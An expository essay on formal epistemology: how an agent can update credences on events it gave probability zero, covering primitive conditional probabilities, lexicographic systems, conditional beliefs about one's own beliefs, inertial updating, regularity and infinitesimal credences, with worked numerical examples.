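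The agent that was certain the weather office was closed is in the same position. It gave probability one to a later credence of 0.3, so the support contains only that point. With finitely many worlds, every null event lies outside the support, because each world is a separate point with no others nearby and the support is exactly the set of worlds with positive probability. An example is the die that shows a five after a friend reports an even number.

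*Towards Machine Wald* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2018) bounds how much the choice of version can matter. If everything that has probability zero under the prior also has probability zero in reality, all versions are equally accurate on average. Otherwise their accuracy can differ widely. Suppose the agent is estimating a quantity that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the data its prior gave probability zero have a true probability of 0.38. The largest possible gap in mean squared error between two versions is then between 0.095 and 0.38. For comparison, always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

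Their condition concerns probability zero, not the support, so a badly chosen version of the conditional probability can also cause errors inside the support, for example if the agent's later credence is in fact always exactly 0.5. The agent can protect itself there by requiring continuity. But 0.63 is outside the support, and the prior leaves the agent's credence in rain at that value completely open. The agent could have such a credence only if it had settled its conditional credences separately, as theories that take conditional probability as basic allow.

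## Can conditional probabilities be defined without dividing by zero?

The ratio formula calculates conditional credences from unconditional ones. We can instead take the agent's conditional credences as basic and treat its unconditional credences as the special case where the condition is true in every world. The agent then has a credence in rain given a state it has ruled out, and we don't need to derive that credence from anything else.

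### Taking conditional probability as basic

Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces this idea to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti developed it formally in the 1930s, and the usual axioms are essentially those that Alfréd Rényi published in 1955. A *primitive conditional probability* is a function P(A | C) of two propositions that satisfies three rules for every permitted condition C:

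- P(C | C) = 1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B | C) = P(A | C) + P(B | C).
- P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C), where "B and C" is also a permitted condition.

The third axiom is the product rule. If C is true in every world, the rule becomes P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B). When P(B) is positive, we can divide by it and recover the ratio formula. When P(B) is zero, any value of P(A | B) satisfies the rule, so the axioms allow a credence given an event of probability zero but don't determine its value.

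However, the product rule does connect credences that share a null condition. The agent that was certain the weather office was closed gave probability zero to "the office issues a forecast", but it can still have opinions about what would happen if the office did. Suppose that, given a forecast, its credence in rain is 0.3, and its credence in a wet forecast matches the office's usual probabilities, 0.8 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it is not. The product rule then requires its credence in rain given a wet forecast to be 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63, as in the original example. The ratio formula could not recover the office's figures from the agent's unconditional credences, but here the agent's state includes them.

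Given a wet forecast, the agent also goes from being certain that the office was closed to being certain that it was open. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, compares this with AGM, a theory of belief change that doesn't use numbers. AGM distinguishes adding a proposition to one's beliefs from revising those beliefs by giving up some that conflict with it. In Makinson's view, the ratio formula only handles adding, and we need primitive conditional probabilities for revising.

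Versions of the theory differ in which null events they treat as usable conditions. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's system of 1940 requires a genuine probability function for every consistent condition. Popper's system, as presented in *Popper Functions* (Koons 2017), also allows conditions that give every proposition probability 1. Under any other condition, the probabilities of A and not-A must add up to 1. If "my state has changed" were a condition that gave every proposition probability 1, an agent that noticed a change would become certain both that it will rain and that it won't. An agent that may be surprised by its own state therefore needs Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's stronger requirement, at least for the states it might find itself in. Makinson shows that Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's functions always yield revisions that satisfy the AGM postulates when the agent's beliefs are the propositions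 with probability 1 and its beliefs after learning A are the propositions with probability 1 given A.

Rényi, de Finetti and Hájek also had a more general reason to start with conditional probability. They held that every probability depends on background information. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, reports that on such a view the ratio formula at best agrees with conditional probability, and at worst is sometimes wrong. Makinson finds the argument from background information weak, because a two-place function still depends on which set of possibilities we chose, so the same reasoning would call for a third place, and then a fourth. He thinks the better reason is the practical one that we sometimes want to condition on a null event, which the ratio formula doesn't allow.

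### A ranked list of credence functions

When there are finitely many worlds, we can write a primitive conditional probability as a ranked list of ordinary probability functions, each concentrated on a different set of worlds. To find the agent's credence given C, we take the first function on the list that gives C positive probability and apply the ratio formula to it. Such a list is a kind of *lexicographic probability system*. Halpern suggests thinking of the functions as hypotheses about how the world works. The agent relies on the first hypothesis until it observes something that hypothesis gave probability zero, then turns to the next.

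Here is a list for an agent that is certain its state will not change:

| World | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| no change, rain | 0.3 | 0 |
| no change, dry | 0.7 | 0 |
| change, rain | 0 | 0.9 |
| change, dry | 0 | 0.1 |

The agent's ordinary credences come from the first function, so its credence in rain is 0.3. The first function gives "change" probability zero and the second gives it probability one, so the agent's credence in rain given a change comes from the second function and is 0.9. But if the agent learns only that it is raining, the first function still applies, and the agent remains certain that its state has not changed. The second function strongly associates change with rain, but this has no effect until the agent observes something the first function rules out.

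Roger Myerson introduced such systems into game theory in 1986 as *conditional probability systems*, because players need beliefs about what would follow a move they were certain nobody would make. Game theorists still use them. For example, *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) defines them alongside a variant with infinitely small probabilities.

*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) gives an example with three levels, each with its own probability function. The first function gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each. The second gives 7/8 to the coin landing on one edge and 1/8 to it landing on another, which has worn thin. The third divides its probability equally between two marked spots. Someone who learns that the coin did not land on a face moves to the second function. If they then learn that it did not land on the first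 edge either, they become certain that it landed on the worn one, because the second function still gives that positive probability. They need the third function only if both edges are ruled out.

With infinitely many worlds, some primitive conditional probabilities cannot be represented by a list. Halpern describes an example, essentially due to Robert Stalnaker, in which all the numbers in any finite set of whole numbers are equally likely conditional on that set. A list representing this would need a function that gives every whole number the same positive probability, and these would add up to more than 1. Spohn had proved that the two approaches agree if probabilities must also add up over countably many exclusive events.

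Even where a list exists, it may give strange conditional probabilities. One of Halpern's lists starts with the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, followed by a separate function for each number that gives that number probability 1. This list defines probabilities conditional on any exact number. But given that the number is either 1/4 or 3/4, an agent using the list would be certain of whichever number's function comes first, whereas Hájek thought that each number surely had probability 1/2.

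Another difficulty is that an agent may be unable to update again after a surprise. Halpern reports a rule by Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel, which drops the functions that gave the new evidence probability zero and conditions the rest on it. In the table above, an agent that learns "change" keeps only the second function. If it then finds that it misread its state and nothing had changed, the remaining function gives this probability zero, so the agent again has no way to update. It could avoid this by keeping its original list and recording its evidence more cautiously, as "it looked as if my state had changed", but the list must then also include possible misreadings.

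### Supposing that one's present credence is different

The null events so far have concerned the agent's later state, but an agent with introspective certainty also assigns probability zero to some events concerning its present state, whether or not it expects to change. If its credence in rain is 0.3, it gives probability zero to "my present credence in rain is 0.63". What should its credence in rain be, conditional on that event?

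A natural answer is a principle like Reflection, but about present credences. With p for the agent's present credences as it describes them, the principle is

P(A | p(A) = n) = n.

Some authors call such principles Miller's principle, after David Miller, who argued in 1966 that a version of it was paradoxical. Brian Skyrms and Jordan Howard Sobel discussed the version for one's own present credences in the 1980s, and van Fraassen thought it should be uncontroversial. Christensen disagreed in *Epistemic Self-Respect* (2007).

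Christensen first argues for the principle, developing an argument of Sobel's. Suppose the agent is certain and correct about its credence in A. If n is its true credence, the condition has probability 1. Conditioning on a certainty changes nothing, so the agent's credence in A stays at n and the principle is trivially true. If n is any other number, the condition has probability zero, so the ratio formula gives no value and the principle places no constraint on the agent.

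The principle becomes a substantive claim if the agent is not quite certain of its own credences, and Christensen argues that it is then false. In his example, psychologists tell him that, like most people raised in his culture, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is the Messiah. He should give their view some weight. But if he does have this credence, he shares it with millions of others, so the probability that he is the Messiah given that he has it must be less than one in a million. The principle would require that probability to be 0.0001, at least a hundred times as high.

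An agent who violates the principle can lose money to a bookmaker who knows their credences. Suppose the agent's credence in A is 0.1 on the supposition that their credence in A is 0.5. The bookmaker can base one bet on the 0.1 and another on the 0.5, then add a side bet on what the agent's credence is, so that the agent loses in every case. Unlike the usual argument for Reflection, this one doesn't require bets at different times. Christensen replies that the bookmaker profits by knowing the agent's credences when the agent does not, and that losing to a better-informed bookmaker is not irrational.

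He does accept a weaker principle. Suppose someone's credence that tomorrow will be sunny is 0.8, and they are 90% sure that this is their credence. They consider themselves an optimist, so given that their credence is 0.8, they think the probability of sun is only 0.6. Their credence in sun should then be between 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, so a credence of 0.8 is incoherent. In general, the closer agents come to knowing their own credences, the closer they must come to satisfying the stronger principle for the credences they actually have. The weaker principle places no constraint on credences they are certain they don't have.

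With primitive conditional probabilities, the principle can fail even for an agent with introspective certainty. The three axioms for conditional probability allow an agent whose credence in rain is 0.3 to have a credence of either 0.63 or 0.3 in rain, on the supposition that its present credence is 0.63. A conditional credence of 0.3 would make sense if the agent thought that only a fault could have given it a credence other than 0.3.

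### Conditional beliefs about one's own beliefs

*Conditional belief types* (Di Tillio, Halpern and Samet, 2014) sets out the possible answers systematically. Samet had earlier modelled an agent by attaching to each world a probability function that gives the agent's credences there. The 2014 paper instead attaches a primitive conditional probability, called the agent's *type*, which contains the agent's exact state and its credences given null events. The model has finitely many worlds and allows conditioning on every possible event about the agent's own beliefs.

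They write Bᵖ(E | C) for the event that the agent's credence in E given C is at least p, and Bᵖ(E) when there is no condition. Ω is the set of all worlds, and X ⊆ Y means that Y is true in every world where X is true. Seven axioms for these events ensure that they come from conditional probabilities. Three further axioms concern how the agent's types in different worlds are related:

- **Introspection:** Bᵖ(E | C) ⊆ B¹(Bᵖ(E | C)). If the agent's credence in E given C is at least p, it is certain of this.
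- **Echo:** if C ⊆ Bᵖ(E), then Bᵖ(E | C) = Ω. If the agent's credence in E is at least p in every world where C is true, then in every world its credence in E *given C* is at least p.
- **Determination:** Bᵖ(E | C) ⊆ B¹(Bᵖ(E) | C). If the agent's credence in E given C is at least p, then given C it is certain that its *unconditional* credence in E is at least p.

Suppose the agent has three possible types, q, r and s, with credences in rain of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 respectively. It is actually type q. The table shows two suppositions that the agent is certain are false, and the credence in rain it may have under each.

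| Axiom | Credence in rain given "I am r" | Credence in rain given "I am not q" |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection alone | any number | any number |
| Echo | 0.8 | any number from 0.1 to 0.8 |
| Determination | 0.8 | either 0.1 or 0.8 |

Introspection makes the agent certain that it is q, but places no limit on what it believes on the supposition that it is not. Echo requires it to adopt the credences of the type it supposes itself to be. If the condition covers several types, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that echo is equivalent to taking a weighted average:

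P(A | C) = the sum, over the types in C, of P(type | C) × (that type's credence in A).

If q considers r and s equally likely given "I am not q", its credence in rain on that supposition is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. This violates determination, because neither r nor s has credence 0.45 in rain. Determination requires the agent to pick a single type that it would be if it were not q. It must therefore rank its other possible types strictly and, given any supposition about itself, adopt the beliefs of the highest-ranked type that fits. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that Stalnaker analysed counterfactual statements the same way, by looking at the single closest world in which the "if" part is true.

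The axioms are in increasing order of strength. Determination implies echo, and echo implies introspection. The second implication holds because a condition always has probability 1 given itself, so the agent's credence that it is r, given that it is r, is 1. By echo, r's unconditional credence that it is r is also 1. Echo also implies the principle that Christensen criticised, even for null conditions. In every world where p(A) = n, the agent's credence is at least n in A and at least 1 − n in not-A. By echo, both bounds also hold for its credences conditional on p(A) = n, so its conditional credence in A is exactly n.

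A drawback of echo is that it limits which propositions can be conditions. Each condition must be true in exactly those worlds where the agent is certain of it. "It is raining" cannot be a condition if it might be raining without the agent being certain that it is. The nearest available condition is "I am certain that it is raining". Di Tillio and colleagues think this restriction makes precise the common idea that a conditional probability is what one would believe if one knew the condition.

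They also warn that echo is not suitable as a rule for learning. If the agent that notices its credence has moved to 0.63 used echo to decide what to believe, it would always keep whatever credence it found. That would be right if a forecast had moved the credence, but wrong if a fault had.

Most game theorists have avoided such questions by not allowing players to condition on their own beliefs. In the standard model, by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi, the conditions concern only the external world, and a player remains certain of its own type whatever it supposes. *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems* (2017) also uses only conditions that are not about beliefs. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this restriction is unavoidable in such a model. Suppose a player thinks it might not rain, and we ask what the player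 believes given that it is certain of rain. The condition makes the player certain that it is certain of rain, but the model requires the player to remain certain that it has doubts, which is a contradiction.

### A game in which the null beliefs matter

Di Tillio and colleagues illustrate their model with a game. Player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or pass. If she passes, player 2 chooses c or d, and then player 1 moves again. She can get 5 after c or 6 after d, but the model includes only two plans for this last move. One yields 5 after c and nothing after d, and the other yields nothing after c and 6 after d. Player 1 therefore has three possible types, one that takes the 2 and one for each plan.

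She is certain that she will take the 2, and thinks player 2 would be equally likely to choose c or d. Game theorists usually hold her belief about player 2 fixed while comparing her options. The first plan is then worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and the second 0.5 × 6 = 3, so taking the 2 is a mistake. The same is true for any fixed belief about player 2, because one of the plans is always worth at least 30/11, or about 2.7.

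Under echo, however, when player 1 supposes that she follows a plan, she supposes that she is the type that follows it and has that type's beliefs about player 2. The type that aims for the 5 gives c a probability of only 0.3, so it expects 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The type that aims for the 6 gives d a probability of only 0.2, so it expects 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. Taking the 2 is rational by this standard because player 1 adopts each other type's pessimism about its own plan when she imagines being that type.

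The example also shows the difference between echo and determination. Suppose player 1, conditional on passing, gives probability 0.6 to being the first of the other two types and 0.4 to being the second. Her credence in c is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. This is consistent with echo but not with determination, which would require her to be certain which plan she would follow.

Di Tillio and colleagues conclude that if we want a player's beliefs about others to be independent of her own choices, we have to assume this explicitly. Whether player 1 should take the 2 depends on this assumption, so her credences conditional on events she has ruled out can affect what she should do even if those events never happen.

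### Choosing the closest belief

Dominiak and colleagues propose a general rule for choosing a posterior after any event, including one with prior probability zero. In *inertial updating*, the agent adopts the probability function closest to its prior among all those that make the new evidence certain. The agent has its own measure of distance between probability functions, whereas Trésor and Lukashchuk's method used a distance between possibilities. The measure only has to make the prior closer to itself than any other function is.

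One option is to use ordinary geometric distance, treating the probabilities as coordinates. When the agent learns E, this rule divides the probability that was outside E equally among the worlds in E. For the agent in the table of changes, the two "change" worlds would get 0.5 each, so its credence in rain would be 0.5. But the rule also changes ordinary updates. In the original example, a wet forecast with rain had probability 0.24 and a wet forecast without rain had 0.14. After a wet forecast, each would gain 0.31, so the agent's credence in rain would be 0.55 instead of 0.63.

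Other distances agree with conditionalization whenever the evidence has positive probability. Under one of these, the agent switches to a second probability function after a null event and conditionalizes that function instead, but the modeller has to build the second function into the distance. For any conditional probability system, Dominiak and colleagues construct a distance that reproduces it. Changing one's beliefs as little as possible therefore doesn't determine a particular credence after a null event, because the result depends on which changes count as small.

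The rule does exclude some preferences. Dominiak and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences fit some version of it if and only if they satisfy three conditions. After each event, the agent must maximise expected utility with unchanging tastes, and it must ignore worlds that the event has ruled out. The third condition, *dynamic coherence*, rules out cycles in its conditional beliefs. Suppose that given "my state has changed" the agent would be certain that a forecast had arrived, and that given "a forecast has arrived" it would be certain that its state had changed. It must then have the same credence in rain after learning either one, even if it gave both probability zero.

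They also prove that the rule is equivalent to Pietro Ortoleva's 2012 *hypothesis testing* model. In that model, the agent assigns weights to several priors but uses only the one with the greatest weight. If the evidence has probability zero under that prior, the agent multiplies each prior's weight by the probability that prior assigned to the evidence, switches to the prior with the highest result, and conditionalizes it on the evidence.

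Suppose the agent gives weight 0.85 to "the office is closed and my state won't change", 0.10 to "the office is open" and 0.05 to "a fault will set my credence to 0.63". It then finds that its credence is 0.63. The first hypothesis scores 0, the second 0.10 × 0.38 = 0.038, and the third 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The agent therefore adopts the fault hypothesis and returns to a credence of 0.3. If the fault had a weight of only 0.03, the agent would adopt the open-office hypothesis and stay at 0.63. An ordinary Bayesian who treated the original weights as probabilities would consider both explanations and arrive at about 0.44. It would have given the observation a probability of 0.088, so it would not have faced a null event.

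### What could justify one choice?

Two agents can agree on every unconditional credence and still disagree completely about what to believe after a null event. Suppose both were certain of staying at 0.3 but find themselves at 0.63. If the first agent's second function is one on which a forecast arrived, it stays at 0.63. If the other agent's second function is one on which a fault occurred, it returns to 0.3. Both agents' lists of functions satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for conditionalization appeals to dynamic consistency, the agreement of earlier and later preferences, but Dominiak and colleagues note that this also places no restriction on beliefs after null events.

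An agent can sometimes use its earlier beliefs as the second function on its list. If the agent whose friend misread the die does this, it will give 1, 3 and 5 a credence of 1/3 each when it learns that the friend was wrong. An agent that read a notice and became certain the office was closed could return to what it believed before it read the notice. This works when the agent became certain by learning something, but not when it has been certain from the start.

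The agent might also base these probabilities on evidence about how changes come about. It may have records of the accuracy of the office's forecasts on days when the office is open, and these support the figures 0.8 and 0.2 even if the agent is certain that today is not such a day. It may also know how often faults occur in similar systems, and what they do. Such evidence can justify the probabilities within each explanation, and sometimes the relative probability of the explanations. But if the agent has good evidence that faults and unexpected forecasts sometimes occur, it is hard to see why it gave them probability zero.

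When there are infinitely many possible states, an agent's conditional credences may not average to its unconditional ones, even if they satisfy Rényi's axioms. For the random point on a globe, the axioms allow an agent to use the uniform distribution on every great circle. Whichever meridian circle it then learns the point is on, its credence that the point is within 30 degrees of the equator will be 1/3. Its present credence is 1/2, so it can foresee that learning the circle will lower this credence. Requiring the averages to match would rule out this set of conditional credences. But it would not determine the credences given any single circle, and it would not constrain credences conditional on states outside the support.

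Makinson doubts that specifying credences for every null condition is always worthwhile. If a natural sequence of approximations is available, as it is for some geometrical problems, choosing that sequence may be less arbitrary than specifying a whole two-place function. He also quotes Vann McGee's view that updating on evidence of prior probability zero has no great practical significance. McGee may be right about exact measurements, which can usually be replaced by intervals. But no interval around 0.63 helps an agent that was certain of staying at 0.3, so the agent still needs some opinion about what could have moved it.

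## Does it help never to be completely certain about oneself?

An agent that gives a nonzero probability to every state it might end up in never has to divide by zero when it finds itself in one of them. It can still be almost certain that its state will not change, for example by giving this a credence of 0.999 and leaving 0.001 for a change. Philosophers call a credence function *regular* if it gives probability zero only to what is impossible, and many think a rational agent's credences must be regular.

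### Why credences might have to avoid zero

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) examines four arguments for regularity, three of them from short passages that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms published in 1980. Lewis wanted an agent to be able to conditionalize on any proposition that is true in at least one world, and the ratio formula allows this only if all such propositions have positive probability. According to *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, a regular prior has the benefit of fitting exactly one Bayesian update rule, while a prior with zeros fits many.

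Lewis and Skyrms also objected that an agent with a credence of zero is stubborn. Suppose an engineer tells the agent that its state has changed. If the agent gave this change probability zero, the probability stays at zero after the report, provided the report itself had positive probability. If the agent gave the change probability 0.001, a report 1,000 times as likely after a change as without one raises that probability to about 1/2.

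Skyrms argues from betting that an agent with credence zero in a possible event should think it fair to give away a ticket that obliges the agent to pay a dollar if the event happens. The agent could lose a dollar and could not gain anything. The remaining argument, which philosophers rarely state, is that a possible event is more likely than an impossible one and should therefore have a higher credence.

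Easwaran rejects all four. An agent with primitive conditional probabilities can learn a null event, and so can come to believe something it gave probability zero. He thinks betting arguments like the one about the ticket need only assume that agents accept prices better than fair. At the fair price, an agent can refuse because it might lose and can't win. Its credence function also need not give possible and impossible events different numbers, because the set of worlds where an event is true already distinguishes them. In *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, Thong (2023) gives a counterexample to Easwaran's way of ranking events and to similar proposals by de Finetti and Hájek, although all of them correctly rank possible events above impossible ones.

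These replies show that regularity is not the only way to prepare for surprises. But it has a practical advantage over primitive conditional probabilities, because it lets the agent's unconditional credences determine all its conditional ones.

Regularity helps only if the agent's set of worlds is wide enough. As Easwaran states it, regularity requires an agent to give positive probability to every world it has not ruled out. An agent whose worlds never include a change in its own state satisfies this requirement even though it is certain that its state will not change. If a change does occur, the agent has given it no positive probability and so cannot update on it by ordinary conditioning.

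### Sharing out the small probability

Suppose the agent gives "my state changes" probability 0.001. It must divide this probability between worlds with rain and worlds without. The table shows two ways to divide it, each for two values of the total probability.

| Change and rain | Change and no rain | Credence in rain given a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
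| 0.0000009 | 0.0000001 | 0.9 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 | 0.5 |

The ratio formula now works, but the answer depends entirely on how the agent divided the small probability. Shrinking that probability while keeping the same proportions doesn't change the answer. In the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, the widths of the strips on the globe play the same role as the agent's shares.

Before the change, the two divisions are almost impossible to tell apart. If the agent's credence in rain is 0.3 given no change, its overall credence in rain is 0.3006 with the uneven division and 0.3002 with the even one. These credences differ by only 0.0004 before the change, but by 0.4 after it.

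We get the uneven division by mixing the two functions of the ranked list in the previous section, with weights of 0.999 on the first and 0.001 on the second. The mixture and the list give the same probability of rain given a change, but they differ in how ordinary evidence affects the agent's credence in a change. If the agent learns that it is raining, that credence rises from 0.001 to about 0.003 under the mixture but stays at zero under the list.

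An agent could try to avoid the choice by treating all the worlds it had ruled out equally. Dominiak and colleagues describe a rule that adds the same tiny number to the probability of every world that had probability zero. If the agent then learns that an event it had ruled out is true, it spreads its credence evenly over the worlds where that event is true, so its credence in rain is 0.5. But that number depends on how finely we divide the worlds. If we split "change and rain" into one world where a forecast caused the change and another where a fault did, and leave "change and no rain" whole, the agent's credence in rain is 2/3.

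If, in the agent's records, an unexpected change occurs in one hour in a thousand and rain follows nine in ten of these changes, then 0.0009 (a change followed by rain) and 0.0001 (a change without rain) are ordinary estimates, and the agent should not shrink them toward zero.

### Trembling hands

Game theorists have used small probabilities in this way since the 1970s. Suppose player 1 can stop the game, go left or go right, and player 2 moves only if player 1 does not stop. Player 2 can't see which way player 1 went. If both are certain that player 1 will stop, player 2's probability that player 1 went left, given that player 1 did not stop, is 0/0. But whether player 1 should stop depends on how player 2 would respond, which depends on that probability.

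Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* introduced an equilibrium concept to deal with the parts of a game that play never reaches. It assumes that players' hands may "tremble", so every available action has at least a tiny probability, and the solution is the limit of the equilibria as the trembles shrink to zero.

*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) made players' beliefs part of the solution. A *sequential equilibrium* specifies a strategy for each player and, for each point where a player may have to move, that player's belief about how the game got there. Every choice must be optimal given these beliefs. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning they are the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies that give every action positive probability.

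If player 1 trembles left with probability ε and right with probability 2ε, player 2 will assign probability 1/3 to left. If right has probability ε² instead, player 2's credence in left is 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. Other trembles can produce any other belief. Consistency is more restrictive when it applies to several beliefs at once. If players 2 and 3 both learn only that player 1 did not stop, they must have the same belief about what player 1 did, because both beliefs come from the same trembles.

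Taking the limit also brings back zero probabilities. Suppose a forecast or a fault would each change an agent's state, and the agent treats them as independent, each with probability ε. Given a change, the probabilities of "forecast only" and "fault only" both approach 1/2 as ε shrinks. The probability of both together approaches zero, because ε² shrinks faster than ε. If the agent adopts these limits and then learns that both happened, updating again requires dividing zero by zero. An agent that keeps ε at 0.001 gives this combination a probability of about 0.0005 after a change, so it can still update.

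The limiting belief is also odd in that no pair of independent probabilities for the forecast and the fault could produce it. If two independent events can each happen without the other, they can also happen together. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, found the same difficulty in games. A player's beliefs can be consistent even though no single conjecture about the other players' strategies would justify them, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed.

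### Too many states

An agent can give every possible state positive probability if there are finitely many states, but not if there is a continuum of them, because by Hájek's counting argument only countably many can have positive probability.

A computer that stores its credence in rain to three decimal places has only 1,001 possible values for it, so this argument doesn't apply to that credence. But the computer may still be unsure about quantities outside itself that could take any real value, such as the exact value of a physical constant, which is one of Easwaran's examples.

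An agent with a continuum of states can still avoid the worst part of the problem by giving positive probability to every interval. Suppose it gives probability 0.999 to staying at exactly 0.3 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over the values from 0 to 1. The value 0.63 still has probability zero, but it is now inside the support. The interval from 0.62 to 0.64 has probability 0.00002, so the agent can condition on it and on narrower intervals.

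Suppose the agent thinks that 90% of changes to any particular value would come from a forecast and 10% from a fault. Its credence in rain, given that the value lies in an interval around 0.63, then approaches 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.60, as the interval narrows. This result still depends on the 90% and 10%, but the agent has at least stated those assumptions in advance.

### Infinitely small probabilities

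The counting argument applies only to ordinary real numbers. Lewis and Skyrms answered it differently, by suggesting that some credences are *infinitesimal*, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson had shown that such numbers are consistent with ordinary arithmetic. His *hyperreal numbers* include all the real numbers, along with infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers.

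Easwaran explains one proof that infinitesimals exist. It starts with all the true statements about real numbers in a suitable formal language. It then adds a new symbol c, a statement that c is greater than zero, and, for each positive real number, a statement that c is smaller than that number. Any finite selection of these statements can be true together, because it mentions only finitely many positive real numbers and c can be a positive real number smaller than all of them. By a standard theorem of logic, there is then a structure in which all the statements are true together, and in that structure c is infinitesimal.

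*Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (2016) shows how to build regular probabilities of this kind. For each finite set of worlds, we calculate an event's probability given that the actual world is in that set. An ultrafilter then combines these infinitely many answers into one by determining which collections of finite sets count as large. If the collection of finite sets containing a given world counts as large for every world, then every world has a positive probability.

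The ratio formula works with infinitesimals. If a change has infinitesimal probability c, and the agent assigns 0.9c to "change and rain" and 0.1c to "change and no rain", then the probability of rain given a change is 0.9c / c = 0.9. If the agent splits c equally, it is 0.5, so the result still depends on how the agent divides c.

Infinitesimal credences do not fully remove an agent's resistance to evidence either. Easwaran points out that evidence with an ordinary positive probability cannot raise an infinitesimal credence to a noticeable one. An engineer's report that could raise an agent's credence from 0.001 to 1/2 would leave an infinitesimal credence infinitesimal, unless the report itself had infinitesimal probability.

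Timothy Williamson's objection from 2007 concerns symmetry. Imagine that someone tosses a fair coin every second forever, and that someone else does the same with another fair coin, starting one second later. Consider three events:

- A: the first coin always lands heads.
- A⁻: the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first.
- B: the second coin always lands heads.

A and B seem equally likely, since each is an endless run of heads from the first toss and the starting time should not matter. B and A⁻ also seem equally likely, because they require heads at exactly the same moments. But A requires one more head than A⁻, so it is half as likely. So P(A) = P(A)/2, which is true only if P(A) = 0. The calculation also holds for hyperreal numbers, so A cannot have an infinitesimal probability.

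A defender of regularity has to deny one of the two equalities. Ruth Weintraub, for example, holds that B is more likely than A. Parker's *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* (2018) defends Williamson's argument and similar ones against technical objections, but the dispute continues. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) describes the physical principles behind some of these criticisms as only "purported". Easwaran agrees with Williamson that the events have probability zero, but thinks our intuition is only that neither of two such events is *more* likely than the other. This becomes a problem with infinitesimal probabilities, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they must be equal.

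Hájek objects that infinitesimal credences are "ineffable", because we cannot say *which* infinitesimal an agent assigns. Easwaran develops this into an argument about physical agents. Suppose that an agent's credences are a function of its physical state, that real numbers can fully describe this state, and that the function is simple enough for standard set theory without the axiom of choice to settle whether it exists. That theory cannot settle whether any function maps real numbers to non-real hyperreals, so the agent's credences in ordinary propositions cannot be infinitesimal. Easwaran thinks that wanting to save regularity is not a good enough reason to reject one of the assumptions about physics or the mind. He accepts the use of infinitesimals to simplify calculations.

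Hofweber's *Cardinality Arguments* (2014) discusses an argument by Hájek, Easwaran and Alexander Pruss that hyperreal numbers only postpone the difficulty, because once we fix a system of hyperreals, a large enough set of possibilities will again force some of them to have the lowest possible probability. Pruss's *Regular probability comparisons imply the Banach–Tarski paradox* proves that if anything like regular probabilities exists, one can divide a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. This implies that some events have no defined probability, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give every possible event a positive one.

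### Learning without becoming certain

An agent with regular credences loses regularity as soon as it conditionalizes, because it becomes certain of its evidence. The agent that trusted its friend's report about the die had regular credences at first, and still could not update when it saw a five. Lewis required regularity only of an agent's initial credences, before it has any evidence, so his requirement does not prevent this problem.

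Richard Jeffrey proposed an update rule for evidence that leaves some doubt. If experience changes the agent's credence in E to q, and affects its other credences only through this change, its new credence in A should be

q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not-E).

Ordinary conditionalization is the special case where q is 1. Suppose the friend's report raises the agent's credence in an even number to only 0.99. Each even number then gets 0.33 and each odd number about 0.0033. If the agent then sees a five, it can raise its credence in five from 0.0033 to 0.99 by the same rule, and none of its credences will be zero.

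The rule also applies to observations of oneself. Suppose the agent assigned probability 0.001 to a change and 0.0009 to a change with rain, and an unclear look at its own state then raises its credence in a change to 0.95. Its credence in rain should then be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87. If it later learns that it misread its state, it can return to a credence near 0.3.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't help an agent that initially gives E probability zero. As Easwaran notes, the rule still uses P(A | E), which the ratio formula leaves undefined when P(E) = 0. The rule also takes q, the new probability of E, as given, so it doesn't determine how much the agent should trust its observation of itself.

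The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from becoming certain about its own credences. Skyrms showed that, under a suitable principle linking credences to beliefs about them, an agent can get the same result as Jeffrey's rule by conditionalizing on a proposition about its new credences. In the example, an agent that sees its own credences perfectly would become certain that its credence in a change is now 0.95, although it is not certain of the change itself. To stay regular, it must also be uncertain of its own credences.

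### The price of doubting one's own credences

Regularity therefore conflicts with introspective certainty. A regular agent whose credence in rain is 0.3, but could have been 0.4, gives some probability to the possibility that its credence is 0.4. In *Second Guessing*, Roush considers this doubt reasonable, because what someone believes is an empirical matter, like the number of people with swine flu.

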